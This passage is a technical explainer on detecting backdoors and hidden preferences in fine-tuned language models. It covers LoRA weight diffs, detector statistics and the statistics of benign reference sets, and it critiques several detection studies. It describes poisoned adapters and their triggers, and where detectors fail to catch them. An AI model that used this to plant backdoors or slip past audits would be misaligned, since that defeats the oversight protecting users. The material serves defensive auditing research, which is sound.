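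A harder test used a 70-billion-weight Llama model that other researchers had trained to follow 52 odd preferences and then to conceal them. One preference was for putting chocolate in recipes even where it doesn't belong. The top tokens related to at least a third of the preferences and included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and several chemical elements. The choice of texts again mattered, because a preference for colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text.

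These results come from comparing each fine-tune with its base, and an AI judge that knew what the training was about decided which tokens were relevant. An auditor without that knowledge would have to decide whether "chocolate" is suspicious. Harmless features of the data can also appear in the output. In another of their experiments, they grouped the raised tokens for a model trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments, and one group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. Benign fine-tunes on documents with similar headings would show that such a group is normal.

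### Why an auditor shouldn't compare LoRA factors

It is tempting to compare the stored factors B and A of LoRA adapters directly. But only their product affects the model, and infinitely many pairs have the same product. For any invertible matrix M,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = B(MM⁻¹)A = BA

A two-by-two example is enough to show the problem, although a real adapter has a much smaller rank than the matrix it changes. Writing each matrix row by row, with a semicolon between rows, let

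B = [1, 0; 0, 2], A = [3, 4; 0, 1], M = [1, 3; 0, 1]

Then M⁻¹ = [1, −3; 0, 1], and the new factors are

BM = [1, 3; 0, 2], M⁻¹A = [3, 1; 0, 1]

Multiplying either pair gives ΔW = [3, 4; 0, 2], which has a norm of 5.39, so the two adapters change the model in exactly the same way. But the norm of the first factor is 2.24 in one adapter and 3.74 in the other, and the norm of the second factor is 5.10 and 3.32, respectively. An auditor who compared factors could flag one adapter and clear the other.

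*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of ignoring this. From a pool of adapters trained on four tasks, the researchers tried to retrieve those most similar to a given adapter, scoring the ten best matches on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking. Comparing the raw factors by cosine similarity scored 36 on average. Their own method, which first computes the singular value decomposition of BA, scored 66. It also uses a trained neural network, which the raw comparison doesn't, so the gap isn't entirely due to the factors. On one of the four tasks, a set of school mathematics problems, the raw comparison did better.

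An auditor can compute the statistics of BA without multiplying out the full matrix. Han and colleagues use QR decomposition for this, as do Pitzalis and colleagues. It writes a matrix as a set of perpendicular unit vectors times a small square matrix. If B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, then BA has the same nonzero singular values as R₁R₂ᵀ. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the auditor finds the singular values of a 16 by 16 matrix instead of one with nearly 17 million entries.

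The stored product may also differ from the actual update by a scaling factor. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) writes the fine-tuned matrix as W + (α/r)BA, where r is the LoRA rank and α is a constant that the person training the adapter chooses. If two rank-16 adapters have the same product BA but α values of 16 and 32, the second changes the weights by twice as much. The norm should therefore include α/r, which is in the adapter's settings file. Variants of LoRA need their own corrections. AdaLoRA, for example, has an additional scaling vector, which Pitzalis and colleagues first multiply into one of the factors.

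A similar ambiguity affects full models. *Interfaces and Modules* describes how an attention block's value and output matrices affect the model only through their product, so both could change a great deal without changing any output. The same is true of the query and key matrices in standard attention, though the position encodings in many current models allow fewer such changes. Ordinary fine-tuning from a common base is unlikely to produce large changes like these, but software that rewrites the weights for efficiency could. The update norm would then be very large even though the model's behaviour was the same. Activation shifts in the running state and changes in next-token probabilities would be close to zero, so checking them would reveal the false alarm.

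### The wrong base model, merging and quantization

If an auditor subtracts the wrong version of the base model, the result includes the difference between the two versions. With W for the true base, W′ for the version that the auditor used and W_S for the suspect,

W_S − W′ = (W_S − W) + (W − W′)

The second part doesn't come from the suspect's fine-tuning, and it can easily be the larger one. An auditor can pick the wrong base model when a developer publishes a plain version and a chat version under similar names, or updates the weights without clearly changing the name. If the fine-tune comes as a separate adapter file, the auditor doesn't have to subtract weights, but still needs the right base model to compute activation and output diffs.

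Many people merge an adapter into the base model before uploading it, so the auditor receives W + ΔW and has to recover ΔW by subtraction, with rounding errors. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the values available near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If the adapter adds 0.00005 to a weight of about 0.02, the sum rounds back to the original weight. If it adds 0.00007, the recorded change is 0.00012. Over a whole matrix, these errors affect the norm and add small changes in directions that the adapter never used. The recovered update therefore no longer has rank 16, and its entropy will usually be too high. Comparing it with unmerged adapters could make a harmless model look unusual.

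Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, causes larger errors. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these were spread evenly between −0.06 and 0.06, they would be 0.008 apart, more than a hundred times the change of 0.00007 in the last example. Real methods choose the values more carefully, but the rounding errors can still be much larger than the update. If the auditor subtracts the original base model from a quantized suspect model, the result is mostly rounding error. If the auditor quantizes the base model first, most entries of the difference are zero and the rest are as large as the gap between adjacent values.

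An auditor who can't obtain the original adapter can merge and quantize the benign fine-tunes the same way as the suspect model. This makes the statistics comparable again, although they may be too noisy to reveal much.

### A detector that uses 20 numbers

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* combines several statistics of ΔW because no single one worked best for every base model. Its detector computes five statistics for the update to each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. The statistics are the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the concentration of the update in its leading directions, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest.

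A logistic regression then combines the 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter is poisoned. Each base model has its own detector, calibrated on adapters that include the 400 benign ones. The three base models are a Llama and a Qwen with about 3 billion weights each and a Gemma with about 2 billion. The detectors classified every held-out adapter correctly. Those adapters covered instruction following, reasoning, question answering, code and classification, so the benign range includes a reasonable variety of tasks.

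The benchmark's standard setting fixes the layer at 21 and the LoRA rank at 16, so benign and poisoned adapters don't differ in either. But the classifier could still reach 100% by learning another difference in how they were trained, such as a higher learning rate for the poisoned adapters.

The detector worked even when the backdoor's content was hard to read from the weights. The poisoned data taught the models to write "HACK" or a variant, and a separate test on the Llama model looked for such words among the 20 tokens closest to the update's strongest direction. The first match had an average rank of 4.75 when 5% of the data was poisoned. At 1%, the words were almost never among the 20 tokens, and the average rank was 20.35 (a rank of 21 means no match).

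The statistics depended heavily on the layer and base model. On a combined measure of how well benign and poisoned adapters separated, layer 9 scored 0.07 and layer 21 scored 0.79. In a comparison of 2,104 adapters, the base model affected the spectral statistics more than poisoning did. Adapters for the same base averaged a cosine similarity of 0.32, compared with −0.15 for adapters with different bases. A benign range from one base model therefore can't be applied to another, even for statistics that correct for matrix size.

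Pitzalis and colleagues tested a smaller version of the detector on PADBench, a separate library of 13,300 adapters. This version pools the attention matrices and computes only five numbers from layer 21. They trained it on one kind of backdoor and tested it on another, using adapters for a news-classification task. The average AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Training on three kinds and testing on the fourth gave 0.47. The detector did little better when it had trained on the same kind of backdoor, with AUCs of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 for three of the kinds, so unfamiliar attacks can't be the whole explanation for the poor results.

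This doesn't refute the original result, because PADBench includes only the query and value matrices. Pitzalis and colleagues therefore couldn't test all 20 numbers, and the original work had warned that a reduced set would probably be less reliable. Still, a perfect score on one collection of adapters is weak evidence about others.

Their own detector keeps much more detail, computing 16 spectral numbers for each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) in each layer. On the same news-classification task, its average AUC was 0.87 after training on one kind of backdoor and 0.94 after training on three. In a broader test with several datasets and LoRA variants, its AUC was only 0.64 on one unfamiliar kind of backdoor.

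### Learning from both labels or from benign models alone

Both detectors learn from examples of benign and poisoned adapters, which makes them different from a benign baseline. According to Pitzalis and colleagues, the smaller detector does begin with one, since it rescales each statistic using a set of benign adapters:

zⱼ = (xⱼ − benign meanⱼ) / benign standard deviationⱼ

A z value of 3 means the adapter is three standard deviations above the benign average on statistic j. A score built on benign models alone could measure how far all the z values are from zero. Logistic regression instead uses the labels to choose a weight for each statistic, then computes w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

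Suppose there are only two statistics, size and entropy, and every poisoned adapter in the training data has a size of z = 3 and ordinary entropy. The classifier learns to give size a large positive weight and to ignore entropy. It will then rate a new attack with unusually small updates (z = −3) as safer than a typical benign adapter, even though the attack's benign-only score will be the same as that of the attacks in the training data.

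However, the benign-only score will also flag a harmless adapter whose entropy is far from average, and the classifier won't. Labels help the classifier ignore differences that don't matter, provided future attacks resemble those in the training data. They also make the method more work, because the auditor needs backdoored adapters for every new base model.

### What benign fine-tunes have in common

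All the statistics so far measure a diff as a whole. If benign fine-tunes of one base tend to change the same directions, an auditor could remove those shared changes and examine the rest. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report finding such shared directions in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They collected 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different instruction task. For each layer, they combined the corresponding matrices from all the adapters, subtracted the average and applied PCA. Most of the information lay in 16 or fewer directions, although 500 unrelated adapters could have used thousands.

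They then rebuilt individual adapters using only the common directions. The rebuilt adapters still worked well, including on tasks that weren't used to find the directions. Adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did far worse.

Some of this common structure may come from training the adapters in a similar way, perhaps even from the same random starting values. But Kaushik and colleagues found similar results for image-generator adapters downloaded from a public repository. When they rebuilt ten of these adapters from common directions, the average score for matching images to captions barely changed, from 19.73 to 19.83.

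An auditor could use the common directions to split a suspect's update into a usual part and a remainder. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors along the common output directions, then

ΔW = UUᵀΔW + (I − UUᵀ)ΔW

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the usual part and the second is the remainder. Their squared norms add up to the squared norm of ΔW, so the remainder's share of the total is a number between 0 and 1. This share doesn't depend on the overall size of the update. If it lies between 0.05 and 0.15 for benign fine-tunes and is 0.40 for the suspect, the suspect has changed directions that the others mostly left alone.

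For a fair comparison, the auditor would need one group of benign fine-tunes to find the common directions and another to measure the normal range of the remainder. The first group would have unusually small remainders because the directions fit those models best. The auditor should also find the directions from the products BA rather than from the separate LoRA matrices, as Kaushik and colleagues did with PCA. Rewriting B as BM can change which directions PCA ranks highest, even though the columns of B and BM span the same space.

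Finding the common directions reliably probably takes many fine-tunes. When Kaushik and colleagues used just five image classifiers, rebuilding them from the common directions lowered accuracy on pictures of pets from 93% to 84%, even though the pet classifier was one of the five. Under idealized assumptions, they also bound the part of the error that comes from having few tasks. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

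Kaushik and colleagues tested the split only for how well the rebuilt models performed their tasks, and no one appears to have published a test of it for auditing. A backdoor might not end up in the remainder. One that removes refusals might use the same directions as harmless fine-tunes that make a model more or less cautious, and a harmless fine-tune on an unusual language might have a large remainder. A first test could compute the remainder's share for backdoored adapters and their matched controls, using common directions from a separate set of benign adapters.

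## How is a suspect scored against the benign set?

Each statistic gives the auditor one number for the suspect and one for every benign fine-tune. A scoring rule turns these numbers into a judgement of how unusual the suspect is. Every rule assumes something about benign fine-tunes that nobody has measured, and when the reference set is small, that assumption can affect the answer more than the data do.

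### Distance from the average

The most familiar rule is the z-score, the distance between the suspect's value and the benign mean, measured in standard deviations of the benign set. In the invented example from the beginning, the ten benign fine-tunes had values between 3.1 and 5.6, with a mean of 4.08 and a standard deviation of 0.73. The suspect had 6.3, so its z-score is about 3.0. If benign values follow a normal distribution with exactly this mean and standard deviation, only about one benign model in 800 will reach 6.3.

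That probability is too low, because the mean and standard deviation come from only ten models. To correct for this, the auditor can divide z by √(1 + 1/n), which gives 2.9 here, and compare the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This raises the probability to about one in 110, but it still assumes that the normal curve holds beyond 5.6, where there are no data. The rank argument, which doesn't need that assumption, gave one in eleven. The auditor can therefore get a false-positive probability of 0.1%, 0.9% or 9% from the same eleven numbers, depending on the assumptions made.

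A single odd reference model can also ruin a z-score. Suppose the 5.6 had been 9.6, perhaps because one training run went wrong. The standard deviation rises to 1.87, the suspect's z falls to 0.97, and 6.3 looks ordinary. A median-based score avoids this:

score = (suspect − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median of the reference models' distances from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. Here the median is 3.95 and the MAD is 0.45, so the suspect scores 3.5 whether the largest reference is 5.6 or 9.6.

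This is an advantage only if the 9.6 is a mistake. If one in ten harmless fine-tunes really does have a value that high, 6.3 is not unusual, and the median-based score exaggerates how unusual it is. An auditor who sees such a model in the reference set should find out how it was trained before choosing a formula that ignores it.

### Estimating what is normal from the data

Geneticists had a similar problem when they began to test thousands of genes at once. They computed a z-score for each gene. In theory, the scores of unaffected genes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, called the theoretical null. In *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, Efron argued for estimating the null from the data instead, because this "empirical null" can be considerably wider than the theoretical one. In one of his examples, a normal distribution with variance 2.50 (a standard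 deviation of about 1.6) fitted better, according to *A generalized Fourier approach to estimating the null parameters* (2009). An unaffected gene would then exceed z = 3 about 3% of the time instead of 0.1%. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that even a seemingly negligible error in the null can lead to large differences in the results.

An auditor with a benign reference set already has an empirical null, since its models are believed harmless. Efron's method is more useful to somebody with thousands of unlabelled fine-tunes, such as a website that hosts them. It assumes that most cases are null (at least 90% in Efron's 2008 paper, *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*) and fits the null distribution to the middle of the histogram, where null cases dominate. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) still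 describes a normal curve with an estimated mean and spread as a reliable replacement for the theoretical null.

With that many cases, one can also estimate how many of the flagged ones are harmless, which a z-score alone can't show. In a prostate-cancer study, 17 of 6,033 genes had a z between 3.1 and 3.3. Under the null, 2.68 were expected, so about 2.68/17, or 16%, of these genes were probably false leads. A hosting site could make the same estimate for adapters with a given anomaly score. But the method may miss most real effects. Efron estimated that about 422 of the genes had a real effect, and only 51 stood out enough to report. The method would also work badly if harmless fine-tunes fell into several groups, because the middle of the histogram might then describe only the largest one.

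### Several statistics at once

An auditor who measures several statistics needs to know whether the combination is unusual. The squared Mahalanobis distance generalizes z² to this case:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the suspect's statistics, μ is the list of benign means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each statistic varies among benign models and how they vary together. For two statistics with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

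D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the size of the weight update and the size of the activation shift have a correlation of 0.9 among benign fine-tunes. A suspect two standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 4.2, which is unremarkable. A suspect two above on the first and two below on the second has a D² of 80. Neither of the second suspect's measurements is alarming by itself, but benign models with large updates almost never have small activation shifts.

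The rule assumes that benign models form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. It also needs enough models to estimate Σ, which has 15 separate entries for five statistics and 190 for nineteen. Because D², like any benign-only score, does not indicate the direction of a deviation, the auditor has to check which statistics caused a high value.

Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, apply this distance to image classifiers. They consider an organization that trained its first model on trusted data and later fine-tunes it on data it can't fully check. To learn what clean updates look like, they split the trusted data in half, train a network on one half, and fine-tune it on the other. They do this 15 times with different splits.

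For each of the 15 pairs, they run clean test images through the network before and after fine-tuning. They group the images by predicted class and, for each class, make a histogram of the values in the last convolutional layer. The distance between the "before" and "after" histograms gives one number per class, so an update has 8, 10 or 43 numbers depending on the dataset. They then compute a new update's D² relative to the 15 clean ones and flag the update if D² exceeds the 99.9% point of the chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are classes.

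Pasini and colleagues tested ten clean updates on each of four datasets, and the rule flagged none of the 40. It flagged 286 of 320 updates with a backdoor, from eight kinds of attack. It did worst on photographs of faces, flagging 57 of 80 backdoored updates. When the models had gone through one further clean update before the test, the rule flagged six of 40 clean updates (15%), although the cut-off was meant to flag 0.1%. The researchers attribute this to the models drifting away from the original reference, and suggest recomputing the clean distribution when new clean data are available.

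### Why the chi-squared cut-off is too low

For normally distributed statistics, D² follows a chi-squared distribution if μ and Σ are the true values for all benign fine-tunes. An auditor has only estimates from n models. The estimated mean is slightly wrong, which adds to the suspect's distance. More importantly, an estimate of Σ from few models makes the spread look too small in some directions, and a suspect that differs in those directions gets a very large D². The exact cut-off for p statistics and n references uses the F distribution:

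cut-off = [p(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − p))] × F(p, n − p)

For five statistics and 20 references, the first factor is

5 × 21 × 19 / (20 × 15) = 1,995 / 300 = 6.65

The 95% point of the F distribution with 5 and 15 degrees of freedom is 2.90, so the cut-off is 6.65 × 2.90, or about 19.3. The chi-squared cut-off is 11.1, which corresponds to an F value of 11.1/6.65 = 1.66. An auditor who used it would flag about 20% of benign models instead of the intended 5%.

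The gap closes slowly as the reference set grows:

| Benign references | Correct 95% cut-off for five statistics | Chi-squared cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 19.3 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 13.5 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 11.1 |

By this formula, Pasini and colleagues' 99.9% chi-squared cut-off, used with 15 references and the 8 classes of the face dataset, should have flagged about 29% of clean updates, or roughly three of the ten they tested. It flagged none, probably because they estimated Σ with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the plain estimate with a simpler matrix in which all the statistics have equal variance and no correlation. This raises the estimated variance in the directions where it was too small, and so lowers D². Their dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign required some such correction, because 15 models vary in at most 14 independent directions and the plain estimate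 therefore has no inverse.

After shrinkage, neither the chi-squared nor the F formula gives the right cut-off, so the 0.1% figure has no firm basis. Even finding no false positives in 40 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 7%. It would be safer to compute D² for extra clean updates that weren't used to estimate μ and Σ, and see how the suspect ranks among them.

### One-class models

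Mahalanobis distance is a simple one-class model, since it learns only from benign examples. Other one-class methods don't assume that the benign examples form an ellipse. One measures the suspect's distance to its nearest few benign neighbours. Another, the isolation forest, splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate the suspect from the rest, with fewer splits indicating a more unusual suspect.

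The choice between Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour score matters if the references fall into clusters. Suppose half are coding models with large updates and half are chat models with small ones. A suspect midway between the clusters is close to the overall mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is low. A nearest-neighbour score would flag it because no benign model resembles it.

Flexible scoring methods need more reference models, because they have to learn the shape of the benign region instead of assuming it. With 20 reference models and 19 statistics, nearly every model is far from its neighbours, so a large distance is weak evidence that a suspect is unusual. More flexibility also doesn't guarantee good results. The one-class detector that Xu and colleagues trained on clean models was almost perfect on one attack and no better than guessing on another.

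The scores also lack a natural scale. An isolation forest might give the suspect 0.71, but the auditor can't tell from the algorithm how often a benign model would get 0.71. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) make this point about one-class methods in general in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. They supply a scale by fitting the one-class model on part of the clean data and using the rest to find out what scores clean examples normally get.

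### Ranks and the minimum number of references

The conformal p-value puts the earlier eleven-ranks argument into a formula:

p = (1 + number of benign scores at least as extreme as the suspect's) / (n + 1)

In the example with ten references, the suspect at 6.3 has a p-value of 1/11, as before. A suspect at 4.6 has two references above it, so its p-value is 3/11, or 0.27. The numerator includes the suspect itself as well as the references above it. Otherwise, a suspect above all ten references would have a p-value of zero, and ten references are too few to justify that.

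The score can be any of those above, including the output of a one-class model, as long as a benign suspect and the references are exchangeable. The score must also be fixed independently of the references that the auditor counts, as *ConfHit* (2026) states. If the auditor fits an isolation forest to 19 benign models and then ranks the suspect among the same 19, the forest will tend to score the models it was fitted to as more normal than a new benign model.

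With n benign models as references, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the number of references limits how strong the evidence can be. The auditor needs at least 19 benign models to reach p = 0.05 and at least 99 to reach p = 0.01, not counting any models used to fit the score. If unusually low scores should count as suspicious along with high ones, the usual correction doubles the p-value, which raises the minimum for 0.05 to 39 models.

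With 19 references, the suspect must score higher than all of them to reach a p-value of 0.05, so a single unusual benign model can cause the test to miss a backdoor. With 99, up to four can outrank the suspect, since (1 + 4)/100 is still 0.05. A larger set therefore makes the test less sensitive to a few unusual benign models, even if the auditor doesn't need a smaller p-value.

The 5% is also only an average over all the reference sets the auditor might have collected. An auditor whose 19 models happen to lie close together will flag more than 5% of benign suspects for as long as that set is in use. For a fixed set of n references, the true false-positive rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1) times the intended rate, rounded down. Bates and colleagues take this result from earlier work. With 19 references and an intended rate of 5%, ℓ is 1 and the chance that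 the true rate exceeds r is (1 − r)¹⁹, so the chance that it exceeds 10% is about 13.5%. With 99 references, that chance falls to 2.5%.

If an auditor flags any suspect that scores higher than all n benign models, being 90% sure that the true false-positive rate is no more than 5% requires 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.1, so n must be at least 45. Bates and colleagues give more general corrections that hold at every threshold simultaneously.

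### Many suspects

A company that screens 1,000 benign adapters at p ≤ 0.05 should expect about 50 false alarms. The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged models. The auditor chooses an acceptable share q, for example 10%, and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The auditor then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the models with the k smallest p-values.

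This requires many benign reference models if backdoors are rare. Flagging a single adapter out of 1,000 at q = 10% requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, which takes 9,999 references. If 50 adapters outrank every reference, each needs a p-value of at most 0.005, so 199 references are enough.

All the suspects share one reference set, so their p-values aren't independent. If the references happen to have low scores, every suspect looks worse. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate, on average over reference sets. But Fisher's method, a common way of combining p-values into one test, can exceed its intended error rate. An auditor might use it to test whether any of one uploader's adapters are abnormal. With three times as many adapters as references, and large numbers of both, a Fisher test with an intended error rate of 5% raises a false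 alarm 20.5% of the time.

### Four clean adapters and thirty poisoned ones

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* has enough detail to try these rules on real numbers. Its adapters turn a small Qwen model into a classifier that labels each prompt as harmless or as an attempt to hijack an application. The backdoor makes the classifier label an attack as harmless if the attack begins with a reference to a certain technical standard. Thirty poisoned adapters were trained on 546 normal examples plus 15 to 24 poisoned ones. Four clean adapters were trained on only the normal examples, each with a different random seed.

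The most successful statistic measures how unevenly training changed the 196 matrices that an adapter covers. It is the standard deviation, across those matrices, of the root mean square weight change in each one. It ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (×10⁻⁴) in the clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 (×10⁻⁴) in the poisoned ones, so any cut-off between 1.052 and 1.062 (×10⁻⁴) separates the two groups perfectly.

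If poisoning had no effect on this statistic, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest values only once in 46,376 times, so poisoning almost certainly affected it in this setting. The result gives much less information about how often the study's cut-off would flag a harmless adapter. The study sets the cut-off at the highest clean value and reports perfect detection with zero false positives. But none of the four clean adapters can exceed their own maximum, so even a useless statistic would have zero false positives by this method.

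A fifth exchangeable clean adapter would exceed the maximum of the first four with probability 1/5, averaged over all possible sets of four. For a particular set, the false-positive rate follows a Beta(1, 4) distribution, so there is a 1/16 chance that flagging everything above the maximum would flag more than half of all clean adapters. The conformal p-value is 0.2 for each of the thirty poisoned adapters, however extreme its score. The study acknowledges that the cut-offs describe these four clean adapters and not clean adapters in general.

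It also describes the smallest poisoned value as exceeding the largest clean one by about an order of magnitude relative to the clean group's spread, but its figures don't support this. The gap is 1.062 − 1.052 = 0.010, which is about a third of the clean range (1.052 − 1.024 = 0.028) and slightly less than one clean standard deviation (0.011). If clean values are normal, the t correction for four references gives the lowest poisoned adapter a p-value of about 0.11 and the highest about 0.004, so only the more extreme poisoned adapters would count as clearly abnormal.

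Another test in the same study shows how an additional clean adapter can exceed such a cut-off. The test puts various phrases in front of attack prompts, measures how often each phrase makes the classifier label the attack as harmless, and subtracts the average rate from the highest. The zero-false-positive cut-off was 0.025, the highest score among the four clean adapters. In a later experiment with a different trigger, a clean control scored 0.031, so the cut-off would have flagged it, although the comparison isn't exact because the list of phrases was longer by then.

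### Other ranks and base models

The study repeated the weight analysis with other LoRA ranks and a larger model from the same family. Spread statistic values are in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Base model and LoRA rank | Clean / poisoned adapters | Clean range | Poisoned range | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 4 / 30 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 / 3 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | 1.000 |
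| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 / 3 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 4 / 19 | 0.578–0.632 | 0.573–0.642 | 0.645 |

The statistic separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones at all three ranks, but the rank-16 cut-off of 1.052 did not work at the other two. It missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. An auditor would need a separate set of benign adapters for each rank.

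On the larger model, the clean and poisoned ranges overlap almost completely, and 11 of the 19 poisoned adapters fall below the highest clean value. Poisoning raised the average by about four clean standard deviations on the small model, but by only about a quarter of one on the large model. The random seed had a much bigger effect, since adapters with the same amount of poison differed by up to 0.064 between seeds, while adapters with the same seed differed by at most 0.027 across the whole range of poisoning. More clean adapters would give a more accurate false-positive rate, but they wouldn't make this statistic better at finding backdoors.

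On a Llama model with about a billion weights, the spread statistic again failed, with an AUC of 0.556. Four other statistics perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. The adapters in all these cohorts were trained on the same classification task, so the results don't show how the statistics behave on other tasks.

### The cost of picking the best of 19 statistics

The study computed 19 statistics for every adapter, including the spread of the norms, and ranked them by how well each separated the 34 adapters. Several other norm-based measures came close to the spread, with AUCs between 0.98 and 0.99. Measures of how far an update concentrates in a few directions scored only 0.52 to 0.64, even though the 20-number detector that separated other adapters perfectly included such measures.

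The more statistics an auditor tries, the more likely a benign suspect is to stand out on one of them by chance. Suppose an auditor has 19 references and flags the suspect if it ranks first on any of 19 independent statistics. The chance of flagging a benign model is then 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%, compared with 5% for a single statistic. Real statistics are correlated (the average norm over all matrices is closely related to the average over some of them), so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

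This matters more when the cohort is small. With four clean and thirty poisoned adapters, a useless statistic has a 2 in 46,376 chance of separating the groups perfectly in either direction. For 19 statistics, the chance that at least one does so is at most 0.08%, so selection can't plausibly explain the original result. With three against three, the chance is one in ten for each statistic, so about two of 19 useless statistics would separate the groups perfectly on average. The four perfect results on Llama are therefore weak evidence, especially since at least three of them are averages of norms and would tend to succeed or fail together. The results at ranks 8 and 32 are more convincing, because the spread statistic had already performed best at rank 16. A useless statistic would have had only a one in twenty chance of passing each of those tests in the expected direction.

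An auditor can correct for testing 19 statistics by multiplying the smallest p-value by 19. This is valid however the statistics are related, but the suspect then needs a p-value of at most 0.05/19, or 1/380, on at least one of them, which requires at least 379 benign models.

Holding out benign models is usually cheaper. Suppose the auditor has 60. The procedure could be:

1. Use 41 of them, together with any available backdoored models, to choose a statistic or to fit a combined score.
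2. Fix every detail of the score, including which direction counts as suspicious.
3. Compute it for the remaining 19 benign models and for the suspect.
4. Rank the suspect among the 19.

The auditor can try any number of statistics in step 1, because the 19 models in step 3 play no part in the choice. If the suspect is benign and exchangeable with them, it still ranks first only one time in twenty. Trying another statistic on the suspect after a disappointing result would bring back the original problem.

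With fewer models, the auditor can avoid splitting them by treating the suspect and the references alike. For example, they could pool 19 references with the suspect, compute each statistic's mean and standard deviation over all 20, and score each model by its largest z-score on any statistic. A benign suspect has a one in twenty chance of having the highest score, no matter how the statistics overlap. This works only if the formula doesn't depend on which of the 20 is the suspect.

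The LoRA study had too few clean adapters to hold any out. Each one took 200 training steps, and the study trained thirty poisoned ones, so it could probably have trained another 19 clean adapters with new seeds. It could then have tested the cut-off of 1.052 on models that weren't used to choose it.

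## How closely must training settings and data volume match?

Adding clean models to a baseline improves it only if their training resembled the suspect model's. The training recipe (method, learning rate, number of steps, batch size, adapter settings and amount of data) affects the size and direction of an update even when every example is harmless. An auditor can tolerate more mismatch when the chosen statistic responds weakly to the settings that differ, and when backdoored models lie far from benign ones.

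### How an update grows during training

Fine-tuning changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the training software computes the gradient g on a batch of examples, which is the direction in which the error would rise fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η controls how far. If η is constant, the update after T steps is the sum of these moves:

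ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

If every gradient is the same vector g, T steps at learning rate η give an update of norm ηT‖g‖, so doubling the steps doubles the update. If the gradients are independent, average to zero and have typical norm ‖g‖, they partly cancel, and the typical norm of the update is η√T‖g‖. This is because the squared norm of a sum equals the sum of the squared norms plus twice the dot products between different gradients, and here those dot products average to zero. Doubling the update then takes four times as many steps.

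Real gradients have a common part and a random part. If m is the length of the average gradient and σ² is the average squared length of the random part, then

average ‖ΔW‖² = η²(T²m² + Tσ²)

Suppose m is 1 and σ is 10. After 10 steps, the two terms in the brackets are 100 and 1,000, so most of the update comes from chance differences between batches. The terms are equal after 100 steps, and after 1,000 steps the first is ten times the second. The update's size therefore grows roughly as √T at first and nearly in proportion to T later. This change comes sooner for narrow datasets, because their examples push in similar directions, so no single correction for training length will suit all benign fine-tunes.

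A larger batch averages away more of the random part. Doubling the batch size halves σ², but it also halves the number of steps for the same number of passes over the data. The table shows the resulting factors for the norm.

| Change, with other settings fixed | Gradients agree | Gradients independent |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate doubled | 2 | 2 |
| Number of steps doubled | 2 | 1.41 |
| Batch size doubled, same number of steps | 1 | 0.71 |
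| Batch size doubled, same passes over the data | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These factors are only a rough guide, because gradients shrink as the model learns and the learning rate usually falls during training. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so weights move by roughly η per step even when the gradients are small. With Adam, a larger batch also reduces the random part less than the table suggests.

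*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) trains a Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of better and worse replies, then repeats the training as a control with the two replies swapped in a random half of the pairs. The texts are the same, but the model has no consistent preference to learn, so the control's update should be mostly random.

The study also has to match the amount of training, either by tokens or by steps. Each language-model run uses the same number of tokens as the ordinary instruction-tuning run of the same base, and additional runs on code match the number of steps instead. The two can differ because each step processes 16 texts of up to 512 tokens. If the code samples are half as long on average, the same number of tokens takes twice as many steps. For weight norms, matching steps is probably better, since Adam moves the weights by about the same amount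 per step however many tokens a batch contains.

### A harmless model with twice the learning rate

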